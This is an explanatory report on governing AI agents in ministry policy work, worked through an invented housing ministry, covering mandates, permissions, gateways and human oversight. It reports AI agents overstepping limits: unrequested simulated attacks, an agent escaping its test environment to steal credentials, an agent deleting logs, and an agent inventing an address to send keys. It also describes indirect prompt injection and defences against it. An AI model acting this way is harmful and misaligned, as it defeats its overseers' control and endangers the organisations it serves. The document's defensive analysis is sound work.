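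Suppose the housing ministry's system finds 600 letters that share a campaign group's wording, and it proposes to count them as one response. The condition on meaning is the doubtful one, because "duplicate" could mean one person's letter that arrived twice or the same text from 600 people. Say the action meets that condition with a probability of 90%, the condition on evidence with 98%, and the other two with 99% each. If the four are independent, the probability that the action meets all of them is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 86%. (If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 86% to 90%.)

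The ministry might require 80% confidence for adding a label that an official can remove, and 95% for changing the summary's count of objectors. At 86% confidence, the system could label the letters "possible duplicates" but would have to ask before counting them as one.

Steps that are acceptable one at a time can be unacceptable together. Armesto and Kolb mention an organisation that lets an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both in the same workflow. They add a further condition that covers the whole sequence. The housing ministry could use such a condition to rule out a chain of steps like the earlier one, in which each step looked clerical but together they left out people in shared housing.

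Armesto and Kolb also suggest measuring whether an envelope stays the same when somebody rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. A ministry can try this with little effort before signing. If the system would merge the 600 letters under "remove duplicates" but not under "remove repeated responses", the clause needs a definition.

### Who estimates the probabilities

The formula doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. Armesto and Kolb allow them to rest on a model's own judgement, so the system that would take an action may also produce the estimates that determine whether it is allowed to. *Accountable partial understanding* warns that how confident an AI system sounds is only weakly related to how reliable it is. People are overconfident too, but they often hedge or ask for help when unsure, and their colleagues learn to recognise these signs.

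High reliability is also hardest to verify for the decisions that need it most. To be 95% sure that a system is right at least 99% of the time, officials have to check about 300 typical cases without finding an error. To be equally sure that it is right at least 99.9% of the time, they need about 3,000. A ministry can check that many labels on letters, but it will never have enough housing subsidy schemes for such a test.

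A severity score that is too low does as much damage as a wrong probability, because it lowers the confidence the system needs to act. If the system classed merging letters as clerical, it would apply the 80% threshold and turn 600 objections into one. Armesto and Kolb accept that people can game such estimates or calibrate them badly. They present the envelope as a framework for future testing and report no trial of it. Both are executives of Taller Technologies, a company that develops software of this kind.

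The envelope is still useful for drafting a mandate if officials estimate only what they can't look up. Software can check records to see whether the minister has approved a text or whether a document is on the list of permitted sources, so neither question needs a probability. Officials should set the severity scores themselves, and for questions of meaning they should compare the system's confidence with people's judgments on a sample of cases. *Accountable partial understanding* recommends checking claims by means that are independent of the process that produced them. A second model with the same prompts, tools and data is not independent in this way.

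### Permissions that narrow as evidence weakens

A mandate should also reduce a system's authority as its evidence weakens or its assumptions become less certain, a recommendation made in *Accountable partial understanding*. The envelope has the same effect, because weaker evidence lowers the probability that an action meets the conditions while the threshold stays the same.

Few officials will want to calculate how much authority a system should have, but they can set it in steps. If the housing ministry's system can read at least 98% of the responses, it may report what share of them support each subsidy. Between 90% and 98%, it may list themes but give no percentages. Below 90%, it may only label responses and report the problem. Officials have to set these steps before the run, not leave them to the system.

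Narrowing a mandate is safer than extending it. Armesto and Kolb prove that if each revised condition is at least as strict as the old one and the set of possible actions stays the same, the new envelope lies entirely inside the old one. A ministry could therefore let the responsible official tighten the mandate at short notice without anyone else's approval. The proof doesn't cover a change that adds a tool or a role, even one meant to make the system safer, so the person who signed the mandate should approve any such change.

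### Decisions hidden in the analysis

Reserving the choice of subsidy for the minister achieves little if the analysis has already determined the answer. Suppose a scheme costs 100 now and yields 180 in 20 years. Analysts *discount* the future benefit, converting it to today's value by dividing it by (1 + *r*)²⁰, where *r* is the discount rate. At a rate of 3.5%, the benefit is worth about 90.5, which is less than the scheme costs, so the analyst recommends against it. At 1.5%, it is worth about 133.6, and the analyst recommends the scheme. The scheme is the same in both cases, so an AI system that chooses the rate also determines the recommendation.

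Both rates come from official British guidance. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the standard rate at 3.5% a year after inflation. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, explains that this rate includes 0.5% because people prefer to have things sooner, 2% because future generations should be richer and so gain less from an extra pound, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. The rate for health benefits is 1.5%, on the argument that the 2% for growing wealth doesn't apply to them.

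An AI system could therefore switch rates without appearing to make a policy choice. If a housing subsidy moves children out of damp rooms, for example, part of its benefit is better health. The system could apply the lower rate by classing that part as a health benefit, or the higher rate by classing it as a saving on rent.

Freeman and Groom recommend a standard rate of 3%, partly because the 2% growth component reflects growth from 1949 to 1999 and now looks too high. According to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ, the Treasury will cut the rate to 3% and publish the details with the budget on 28 October. At 3% the example scheme is worth 99.7, just short of its cost, and it would break even at about 2.98%. During a change like this, a system that takes its rate from last year's guidance may give the wrong recommendation while citing a genuine official document.

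Even when the discount rate is fixed, assuming that benefits grow in value can have nearly the same effect as lowering the rate. Freeman and Groom would end the special rate for health and instead let analysts assume that the money value of health rises over time. If the 180 in the example is a health benefit whose value grows by 2% a year, it is worth about 134.4 at the standard 3.5%, almost the same as at 1.5% without growth. A mandate that reserves the discount rate should also reserve assumptions about the growth of benefits.

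*Distributional weights*, which count a pound as worth more to a poor household than to a rich one, raise a similar problem. The usual method divides the median income by the household's income and raises the result to a power, which is 1.3 in current British guidance. Freeman and Groom consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible. Suppose subsidy A gives £40 million to households on half the median income, and subsidy B gives £100 million to households on the median. With a power of 1.3, A counts as about £98 million, slightly less than B, but with 1.5 it counts as about £113 million and wins. Better data wouldn't settle which power is right, just as it wouldn't settle the earlier choice between preventing evictions and lowering rents.

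The *baseline*, which the Green Book calls "business as usual", is the forecast of what would happen without the new policy. If landlords would evict 5,000 households without the subsidy and 4,000 with it, the subsidy prevents 1,000 evictions. But if the system's baseline includes a pending tenancy law that is expected to cut evictions to 4,300 anyway, the estimate falls to 300. Reasonable analysts could defend either forecast.

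The choice of options is the easiest of these decisions to miss. Under the Green Book, analysts draw up a long list of options, remove whatever fails to meet the objectives, and study the remaining shortlist in detail. If one objective is to help tenants within a year, analysts will remove building more homes before they work out what it would cost or achieve. A minister who reads only the final ranking won't know it was an option.

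The Green Book doesn't let analysts choose an option solely on its ratio of benefits to costs. It defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that also includes risks, effects on different groups and benefits that can't be priced. An AI system that recommends whichever option has the highest ratio leaves these other factors out.

Ministers can't approve every assumption in an analysis, so the mandate needs a way to identify the important ones. The Green Book asks analysts to calculate *switching values*, which show how far a key assumption would have to move before an option stopped being value for money. In the example, the switching value is a discount rate of 2.98%. A mandate can apply the same idea to the ranking of options. If varying an assumption within its plausible range could change which option ranks first, a person chooses its value. Otherwise the system may use the standard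 value and record that it did so.

British guidance on testing the discount rate is unsettled. *Forthcoming change* (2026), a notice about the Department for Transport's appraisal rules, reports that the February Green Book added a sensitivity test for the rate. Freeman and Groom recommend removing such tests because they think the Treasury should state one best view of social welfare and every public body should apply it. That is a good reason to stop a ministry, or its AI system, from choosing whichever rate suits it, but a weaker reason not to tell a minister that the recommendation depends on the rate. If the Treasury accepts the advice, a ministry could still test the baseline and its other assumptions.

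### A mandate for the housing ministry

The mandate below is for the invented ministry, and its figures are illustrative. It splits the work into two stages so that the minister can set the criteria after learning what people wrote.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stage 1: sort and summarise the 40,000 consultation responses. Stage 2: compare subsidies for the minister and draft a recommendation. Stage 2 starts when the minister has signed the objectives, shortlist and criteria. |
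| Sources | The consultation inbox; the ministry's current rent and eviction data; the finance ministry's appraisal guidance in force on the day of the analysis. The system does not follow instructions contained in responses. |
| Outputs | Labels; a summary that links each claim to the letters behind it and lists every theme, however few people raised it; a comparison table; a draft recommendation. |
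| Actions | The system may read, copy and label responses. It may not delete, move or answer them. It may post the announcement only in the exact words that the minister has approved. |
| Reserved decisions | The minister decides the objectives, the shortlist, the criteria, the weights between groups and the final choice. The chief economist decides the baseline, the classification of benefits and their assumed growth. The finance ministry sets the discount rate. |
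| Escalation | The system asks the responsible official before it counts several responses as one, when sources conflict, and when a plausible change in any assumption would change which subsidy comes first. It leaves the item untouched until she answers. |
| Weak evidence | If the system can read less than 98% of responses, it gives no percentages. If it can read less than 90%, it only labels letters and reports the problem. |
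| Limits | £6,000 in computing charges and eight weeks of running time. The system stops when it reaches either. |
| Responsible official | The head of housing analysis (name), or her deputy (name). Either may pause the system at any time. |
| Expiry | 31 March, the day after the announcement, or the day the supplier changes the model, whichever comes first. Renewal needs the minister's signature. |

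The clause on reserved decisions divides the hidden choices between three people or bodies because they require different kinds of authority. Weights between groups are political, so the minister sets them. The chief economist chooses the baseline because it is a forecast and the minister has no special skill at forecasting, but she should know which forecast was chosen. The discount rate has to be the same across government, so nobody in the ministry may alter it.

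### Narrow and broad mandates

This mandate is fairly narrow, and narrow mandates take up officials' time. Suppose the system must refer a letter to an official whenever its confidence in the label is below 95%, and that this applies to 4,000 of the 40,000 letters. At three minutes each, officials would spend 200 hours on them. A broader mandate might lower the threshold to 70%, leaving officials only 400 letters, which would take 20 hours. If the system mislabels one in ten of the 3,600 letters it no longer refers, the ministry saves 180 hours and misfiles 360 letters. The narrow mandate therefore takes half an hour of an official's time for each mistake it prevents, assuming that officials catch them all.

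Whether the errors are acceptable depends on whose responses they affect. Errors scattered at random among 40,000 responses would barely change the summary. But if most of the errors affected people who write in poor English, the summary could omit the views of a whole community.

Narrow mandates also take longer to write and go out of date sooner. Armesto and Kolb use the term "overclosure" for limits that are tighter than the policy and the risk require, such as requiring an agent to ask permission for a trivial step it could easily undo. They warn that too many conditions can make a system unusable or move the work to reviewers. An official who has to confirm thousands of obvious labels may stop reading them.

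A broad mandate is quick to write and lets the system handle cases that nobody foresaw. It causes problems for the ministry later, because the system fills each gap with its own choice, and officials may not find out until somebody challenges the result. In the subsidy comparison, a broad mandate would leave the system to choose the baseline and the shortlist, which could affect thousands of households.

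The ministry can make the mandate wider in some clauses than in others. Labels are easy to correct, so it could loosen the terms for them and check a random sample. It should keep the narrow terms for the baseline, the weights and the shortlist, because these raise only a few questions and a wrong answer could change which subsidy the minister chooses.

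## Enforcing the limits in software

A ministry can implement a clause such as "the system may not delete responses" as an instruction or a permission. An instruction is text that the model reads, usually at the start of its prompt. A permission is a setting in the software that carries out or refuses the model's requests. If the system's account doesn't have permission to delete responses, they stay in the inbox even if the model tries to delete them.

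*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain-language limits are convenient but not reliable enough to use alone. A phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, two instructions can conflict, and an outsider may insert other instructions. Permissions avoid these problems because the software that applies them doesn't have to interpret ordinary language. A model that has misunderstood its task or been tricked still can't open a folder that its account doesn't have permission to open.

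In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. They describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access to a company's whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. If the company had let it change only the software it was supposed to update, the agent could not have deleted the logs, even after accepting the request.

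Instructions are still necessary because permissions cannot make a summary fair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against relying on instructions as the only defence, and recommends also asking what an agent could reach if somebody misled it.

### Small error rates over long runs

Suppose an agent stays within its scope on 99.9% of its actions, and its errors are independent. In a run of 2,000 actions, it has about a 13.5% chance (0.999²⁰⁰⁰) of committing no breaches, and it commits two on average. For 99% of such runs to be free of breaches, the agent could go out of scope only about once in every 200,000 actions. The hypothetical housing ministry's system needs at least 40,000 actions just to label the letters, and at 99.9% it would commit about 40 breaches in doing so.

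Real errors are rarely independent. A system that misreads a clause will probably misread it the same way on every letter the clause affects. If breaches come in bursts of 20, the same error rate produces about one burst every ten runs. About 90% of runs have no breaches, but a bad run has at least 20. In the extreme case, every action goes wrong in one run out of 1,000 and the other 999 runs have no breaches. Every run could also contain exactly two breaches, so that none is clean. A supplier who quotes only an error rate per action has therefore told the ministry very little about how often a whole run will stay within the mandate.

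If a check outside the model blocks 99% of out-of-scope actions, and its misses are independent, the chance of a run of 2,000 actions with none out of scope rises from 13.5% to about 98%. The independence assumption is doubtful here too, since a badly written rule lets the same action through every time. But a consistent fault is easier to find in testing, and correcting the rule fixes it for every later run.

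### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

More capable models do not necessarily stay within their limits more reliably. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested simulated attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on an Australian government portal.

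This evidence makes it unwise for a ministry to assume that a better model will need fewer permissions checks. It doesn't show how often an agent sorting letters would exceed its scope. The institute was testing hacking ability without the usual safeguards, and the company that shelved its model had noticed the problem.

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tsipursky recounts in FedScoop that the agent left its developer's test environment, stole credentials and carried out roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Many of them failed, but the agent kept trying until a series of them worked. A ministry should therefore treat repeated refusals as a warning. An agent that asks three times for a file outside its mandate should lose its access until an official has looked at why.

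### Rights and credentials

Security engineers have long followed the principle of *least privilege*, giving a program only the access its task requires. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre adds that the access should last only as long as it is needed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The centre considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't contain it.

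For policy work, this means separating the rights to read, draft, send and publish, which an ordinary office login often combines. The housing ministry could give one account the right to read and label letters and another the right to write drafts in a single folder. Neither account needs the right to send email. A short program with no AI in it could post the announcement, so the ministry would never have to give a language model the right to publish.

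An agent can also choose a plan that needs more access than the task does. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compare two ways to prepare a report. One agent processes approved records on the organisation's own computers. Another retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, but the first produces an adequate report with less disclosure. An official who checks only whether the agent needs the access it has requested would approve both plans, so she should also check whether another plan would need less.

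A credential is the password, key or token that a program uses to prove its identity. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, and fresh proof of identity before each privileged action. Its guidance describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because every action is logged under a trusted identity. Short-lived credentials would have limited how long the attacker had access, though they would not have prevented the break-in. Credentials with narrower permissions would have prevented the attacker from changing contracts.

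South and colleagues' proposal for *authenticated delegation* addresses a related problem, which is how another organisation's computer can tell whom an agent represents. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or allow a calendar app to read their flight bookings. The proposal uses three digital tokens:

- **A user token** identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
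- **An agent token** identifies the AI system and can list its capabilities and limitations.
- **A delegation token** refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do for that person and until when. The person signs it digitally.

Suppose the housing ministry's system needs eviction figures from the courts service. The head of housing analysis logs in, registers the system with the identity management service, and signs a delegation token that covers only those figures. The system presents the token to the courts' database, which checks the signature, the expiry date and whether anyone has withdrawn the token, then releases the figures. If the system requests the tenants' names, the database can refuse because the token doesn't cover them.

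The signature proves that the head of housing analysis granted the access, but not that she had the legal power to grant it. The proposal also leaves much of the hard work to whoever writes the permissions. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and databases, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Software can enforce resource limits fairly easily because it can list the files. They suggest that a language model translate an official's plain-language limits into formal rules about resources, which the official then corrects and approves. That would save time, but an official who can't read the formal rules can't check the translation she is approving.

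Governments can't yet buy agents that meet a settled American standard for enforcing these limits in software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a possible project on the subject for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, was still asking for comments in November, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

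### When agents pass work to other agents

An agent may create *sub-agents* to do parts of its job. Some credentials use cryptography to prevent the agent from passing on more authority than it has. Each agent in the chain can add restrictions to the credential before passing it on, but can't remove any. If the housing ministry's system may read letters but not delete them, no sub-agent it creates can delete them either.

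*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes the delegator, the agent that hands over a task, from the ultimate principal, the one the work is ultimately for. The two may differ, so the ministry's records should connect every sub-agent to the official who signed the mandate. The joint guidance recommends recording chains of grants with expiry times.

Sub-agents that each obey the rule can still break a limit together. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one item, and they buy two. If the housing ministry's system let each of three sub-agents spend its full £6,000 computing budget, they could spend £18,000 in total.

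To stop sub-agents from jointly overspending, the software should make each one reserve money from a shared account before spending it. The software has to check the balance and make the reservation in a single step, or two sub-agents could both claim the last £500. It also has to keep money reserved when a request times out, because the supplier may have done the work and charged for it. This is harder with an agent than with an ordinary program, because an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the job or switching tools, so the second attempt no longer looks like a repeat of the first.

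### A gateway between the model and its tools

A *gateway* is a program that receives every request an agent makes to use a tool and checks it against written rules before acting on it. Suppose the ministry's AI system sends a request to post a document on the ministry's website. The gateway checks that this account may publish and that the page is on the permitted list. It then compares the document with the text that the minister approved, using a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a comma. If all the checks pass, the gateway posts the document with its own credential, so the AI system never holds the password to the website.

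The gateway has to make these checks for every request. In another scenario from the joint guidance, a customer-support agent relies on permissions that the organisation checked only once, at start-up. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's components uses the old approvals to reach account functions that should have required a new check each time.

Rules can also lose their meaning on the way from the mandate to the gateway. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that just says the agent may send mail. The mail server checks the credential, finds it valid, and would let the agent send anything to anyone. No component has malfunctioned. If *P* is the set of effects that the approved policy allows and *E* is the set of effects that the controls let through,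 the controls are safe only if

*E* ⊆ *P*

or in words, if everything they let through is something the policy allows. In the mail example, a message to Bob belongs to *E* but not to *P*. A tester can look for such cases by trying forbidden actions as well as permitted ones.

The check also depends on an accurate description of what each tool does. In Canada's example, a ticketing system closed cases when an agent drafted replies. A gateway would have allowed this if the tool had been described as only saving drafts. Zhou and Zhang suggest that every tool come with an "effect contract" listing the data it can read, the recipients it can send data to and the changes it can make. The ministry would need to check the contract again after each update, because a tool may begin to forward data to an outside company while keeping the same name and accepting the same commands.

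An isolated workspace limits the damage from errors that get past the gateway. The ministry can copy the 40,000 letters to a separate area with no connection to the internet or the live inbox, and let the system work on the copy. If the system scrambles the labels, officials can discard the copy and start again. The joint guidance also recommends running agents where they can't write to the logs, so that they can't alter the evidence of what they did. Isolation is less convenient, because somebody has to move new letters in and finished work out.

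Isolation can't help with an action meant to affect the outside world, such as publishing an announcement or sending a letter, so a person still has to confirm it first, as under Canada's rule on checkpoints. Under the joint guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related steps into one clearly limited request to avoid "prompt fatigue", South and colleagues' term for when people stop reading the requests they approve. The minister could approve the text, the web page and the publication time together, and the system would need to ask again only if one of them changed.

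### Hostile text in a consultation response

In a public consultation, anyone in the country can submit text to the ministry's system. Someone could send a letter complaining about rents and add a paragraph telling AI systems to treat every letter from a landlord as a duplicate. A human reader would find this odd and ignore it, but a language model receives the official's instructions and the letter as text in the same context, and it may act on both. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. *Accountable partial understanding* points out that an outsider has to deceive a human colleague to manipulate them, but may be able to steer an AI agent just by influencing its inputs.

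Filters that look for suspicious wording help only a little, because an attacker can reword the message. Stronger designs separate untrusted text from commands. One of them, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that outside text can supply facts without determining the program's steps.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more flexible version of this idea. Before the system goes into use, its operators list every tool that can change something, along with the details that could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment. For each user request, a language model reads the request and other trusted information, but none of the outside text, and sets a rule for where each detail may come from. For example, it might allow an email address to come from the user's request or from an authenticated message by a sender the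 user named. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything the agent reads. Before any action that changes something, the software checks that each protected detail appears in a permitted source. Rewording the hostile text doesn't affect this check, because the software doesn't interpret the text.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks that involve shopping, managing software projects and everyday errands. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 49.6% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.3% succeeded with ROPE. But when nobody was attacking the agent, it completed about a fifth fewer tasks with ROPE (22 of 60) than without a defence (28 of 60).

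Rival defences completed fewer tasks. DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan based on the original request, completed 11 and let 3.2% of attacks through. CaMeL completed none. PFI, which hides untrusted content from the part of the system that plans, completed nine. In one of PFI's failures, the agent had to email access keys to a colleague but couldn't see her address, so it made one up and sent the keys there.

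When attackers repeatedly revised their messages to get past each defence, DRIFT's failure rate with another model, Qwen3-235B, rose from 7.1% to 28.5%, while ROPE's hardly changed. But Ma and colleagues designed ROPE themselves, and the four agent models they tested are much older than today's leading models. Newer models might complete more tasks or resist more attacks on their own. The results are therefore better evidence of how the defences compare than of how often a ministry's system would fail today.

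ROPE's refusals can be frustrating even when they are correct. In one task, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE couldn't distinguish a genuine number in an untrusted document from one that an attacker had put there, so it blocked the payment.

The 51 attacks that still succeeded across Ma and colleagues' standard tests matter more for policy analysis. In 23 cases the harm lay entirely in what the agent told the user, and in 21 it lay in the wording of a message to a legitimate recipient. In the other seven, the user had relied on a source that the attacker could write to for a sensitive detail. ROPE protects the details of actions but not free text. A consultation summary is free text, so ROPE would not stop a letter from leading the system to misdescribe tenants' views.

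The housing ministry can protect the labelling of letters more simply, by using a model with no tools that reads one letter at a time and returns a single label from a fixed list. A hostile letter could then do little more than receive the wrong label, which would have a small effect. Zhou and Zhang warn that restricting a model's answers does not in itself make them safe. If the question is whether a draft has approval for release, a single "yes" based on the wrong source could lead to the publication of confidential data. The gateway must check for the minister's approval in her own authenticated record and ignore any letter presented as coming from her office.

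The summary is harder to protect because the system has to combine many letters. The ministry could give the system the labels and short extracts instead of the full letters. This would leave less room for hostile instructions but might lose the detail that made a letter important.

### The ministry's mandate as permissions

The table below translates the invented ministry's mandate into settings that its technical staff could apply. "Partly" means that software can enforce part of a clause but a person has to check the rest.

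| Clause | Permission or check | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The tools for stage 2 stay locked until the minister signs the objectives, shortlist and criteria. | **Partly.** It can verify the signature, but not whether the work serves the purpose. |
| Sources | Read-only access to copies of the responses, the rent and eviction data, and the current appraisal guidance. | **Yes** |
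| Instructions inside responses | The model that labels letters has no tools and must choose from a fixed list of labels. | **No.** This limits the harm, but software can't tell whether a letter influenced the summary. |
| Outputs | The gateway rejects a summary if any claim lacks a link to a letter. | **Partly.** It can't tell whether the letter supports the claim, or whether a theme is missing. |
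| Handling responses | Rights to read, copy and label. No rights to delete, move or reply. | **Yes** |
| Publishing | A separate program posts the announcement only if its hash matches the approved text. | **Yes** |
| Reserved decisions | The system can read the discount rate, baseline, weights and criteria but can't change them. | **Partly.** It can't detect a value judgement in the wording or in an assumption that nobody listed. |
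| Counting several responses as one | The tool that merges responses needs the responsible official's approval each time. | **Yes**, if the system has no other way to produce the count. |
| Conflicting sources | The system has an instruction to stop and ask. | **No**, except where the conflict is between matching figures in two datasets. |
| Assumptions that could change the ranking | A conventional program repeats the comparison across the range that officials set for each assumption. | **Partly.** It can test only the assumptions and ranges on its list. |
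| Weak evidence | A conventional program counts unreadable files and removes the percentages if too many fail. | **Partly.** A badly scanned letter may open normally and still produce nonsense. |
| Limits | One shared account of £6,000 for the system and any sub-agents, and a timer that stops the run after eight weeks. | **Yes** |
| Responsible official | Only the head of housing analysis and her deputy can grant approvals, and either can pause the system. | **Partly.** It can check who approved a request, but not whether she understood it. |
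| Expiry | Credentials end on 31 March or the day after the announcement, and earlier if the model's version number changes. | **Partly.** It depends on the supplier to report every change of model. |

Software can enforce the clauses on access, money and dates well because it can count or compare what they limit. It does much worse with the clauses on meaning, which cover most of what could change the minister's choice of subsidy. For example, the system could leave people in shared housing out of the summary without triggering an alert, even if every permission in the table worked correctly.

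The ministry can make some of these clauses easier to check by changing the task. For example, it can't program a gateway to recognise a missing theme, but it can require the system to file every letter under at least one heading, then use a conventional program to compare the headings with the summary. If the summary left out a theme that 40 people raised, the program would find a heading with 40 letters and no matching paragraph. If the system had filed those letters under "other", an official would still have to read them to find the theme.

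## Making sure the official really decides

If the head of housing analysis signs whatever the AI system proposes, she has the formal authority and the system has the real authority, even when every permission works as intended.

The minister sees mostly what the system has selected, and its advice can also change before it reaches her. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026), a theoretical paper without new data, uses the term "qualification attrition" for the gradual loss of assumptions, doubts and dissent as analysis passes from one stage to the next. In the invented housing ministry, the subsidy would prevent 1,000 evictions, or only 300 if a pending tenancy law passes. Suppose an analyst shortens this to "up to 1,000 evictions", and the minister's office then writes "about 1,000 evictions" in a one-page briefing. Each edit looks minor, but the minister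 chooses the subsidy without learning that its main benefit depends on whether the tenancy law passes.

According to Hill, a short summary can keep the condition that matters and a long report can bury it, so length is not the cause. In this example, the analyst knew about the condition, but the choice was the minister's, and the minister didn't know about it.

### A model of real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models mathematically how this happens between people. A principal has to choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. She hires an adviser to investigate them and can also investigate them herself. She has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the adviser has probability *e*. Either can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort.

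If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because she would expect to do worse by guessing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The adviser therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose the adviser is informed 90% of the time. If the principal is informed 20% of the time, the adviser has real authority with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If she is instead informed 60% of the time, that probability falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. She has the same formal authority in both cases.

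The cost to her depends on how well his aims match hers. Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, and α the share of that value she can expect from his favourite. Before she counts the cost of investigating, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

With *B* at 100 and α at 0.7, this comes to 70.4 when she is informed 20% of the time and 85.2 when she is informed 60% of the time, a gain of 14.8 from the extra investigation. With α at 0.95, the gain is only 5.8. Raising *E* adds (1 − α*e*)*B* times the increase, so checking helps most when the stakes are high and the adviser is unreliable or wants something different.

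The same expression explains why sensible people stop checking. As an adviser improves, *e* rises and the benefit of checking him falls. Aghion and Tirole also show that a principal learns less about each project when she supervises too many people, and that she spends less time investigating when a decision is urgent. In both cases she approves more proposals that she doesn't understand, even though she may be using her time reasonably.

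### Where an AI adviser doesn't fit

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser works less hard if he expects the principal to overrule him, so raising *E* also lowers *e*. (The example above ignores this by holding *e* at 0.9.) Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm can gain from keeping its managers a little overloaded, because staff show more initiative when nobody has time to interfere. An AI system doesn't work less hard when an official rejects its drafts, so a ministry that overloads its reviewers loses control without getting better work from the software.

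The other differences make an AI adviser more dangerous than the formula suggests. In the model, an adviser who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, but a language model may still produce a fluent recommendation. If it always recommends something, and an uninformed official always accepts, it has real authority with probability 1 − *E*. When *E* is 0.2, that probability is 0.8 instead of 0.72, and the extra 0.08 comes from cases in which neither the official nor the AI knew the answer.

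The principal in the model also knows whether she is informed. A minister who has read a good summary may feel informed when she has learned only what the system included, and reading more of its output won't make her independent of it. Suppose she believes that *E* is 0.6, but in half of the cases where she thinks she is informed, she is relying entirely on the system's account. Her actual *E* is then 0.3, and the system's real authority is 0.63, not 0.36.

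Finally, Aghion and Tirole treat α as a known, fixed number. A minister who has worked with an adviser for years has some idea of his aims, but she knows much less about how a supplier's training has shaped a model's choices. An update could also change those choices overnight.

### How well officials check algorithms

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and the manuals for two controversial kinds of risk score. Twenty restrict decisions that algorithms make alone, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines this precisely.

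Green concludes from earlier research that people can't reliably provide the oversight these documents call for. They sometimes trust an algorithm too much and sometimes too little. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges have often overridden an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and some studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A general instruction to trust the algorithm less might help the police but would probably make the judges' decisions worse.

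Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes people comfortable with tools that should have been rejected, and shifts the blame for the tools' faults to junior staff. He wants agencies to justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before using it. This process would be slow, and excessive for a tool that labels letters. But the demand for evidence is reasonable, because a ministry that relies on a reviewer to catch errors is claiming that the reviewer can catch them.

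More encouragingly, Green notes that staff using Allegheny County's child-welfare score were able to override many of its errors. The underlying study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), also reviews what makes automation bias more or less likely. Complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on a system, while having to answer to other people has protected against it. A ministry can at least give officials more time and make them answer to others for their decisions.

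In public-sector experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The two groups followed the prediction to a similar degree, so the experiments found no automation bias. This shows only that participants gave bad advice no extra weight when it was attributed to an algorithm. Both groups may still have relied on it too much.

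In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it again made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". They did not find it when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, but that was soon after the childcare-benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination. If selective adherence occurs in policy work, an official who already thinks tenants exaggerate will be quick to approve a summary that supports that view.

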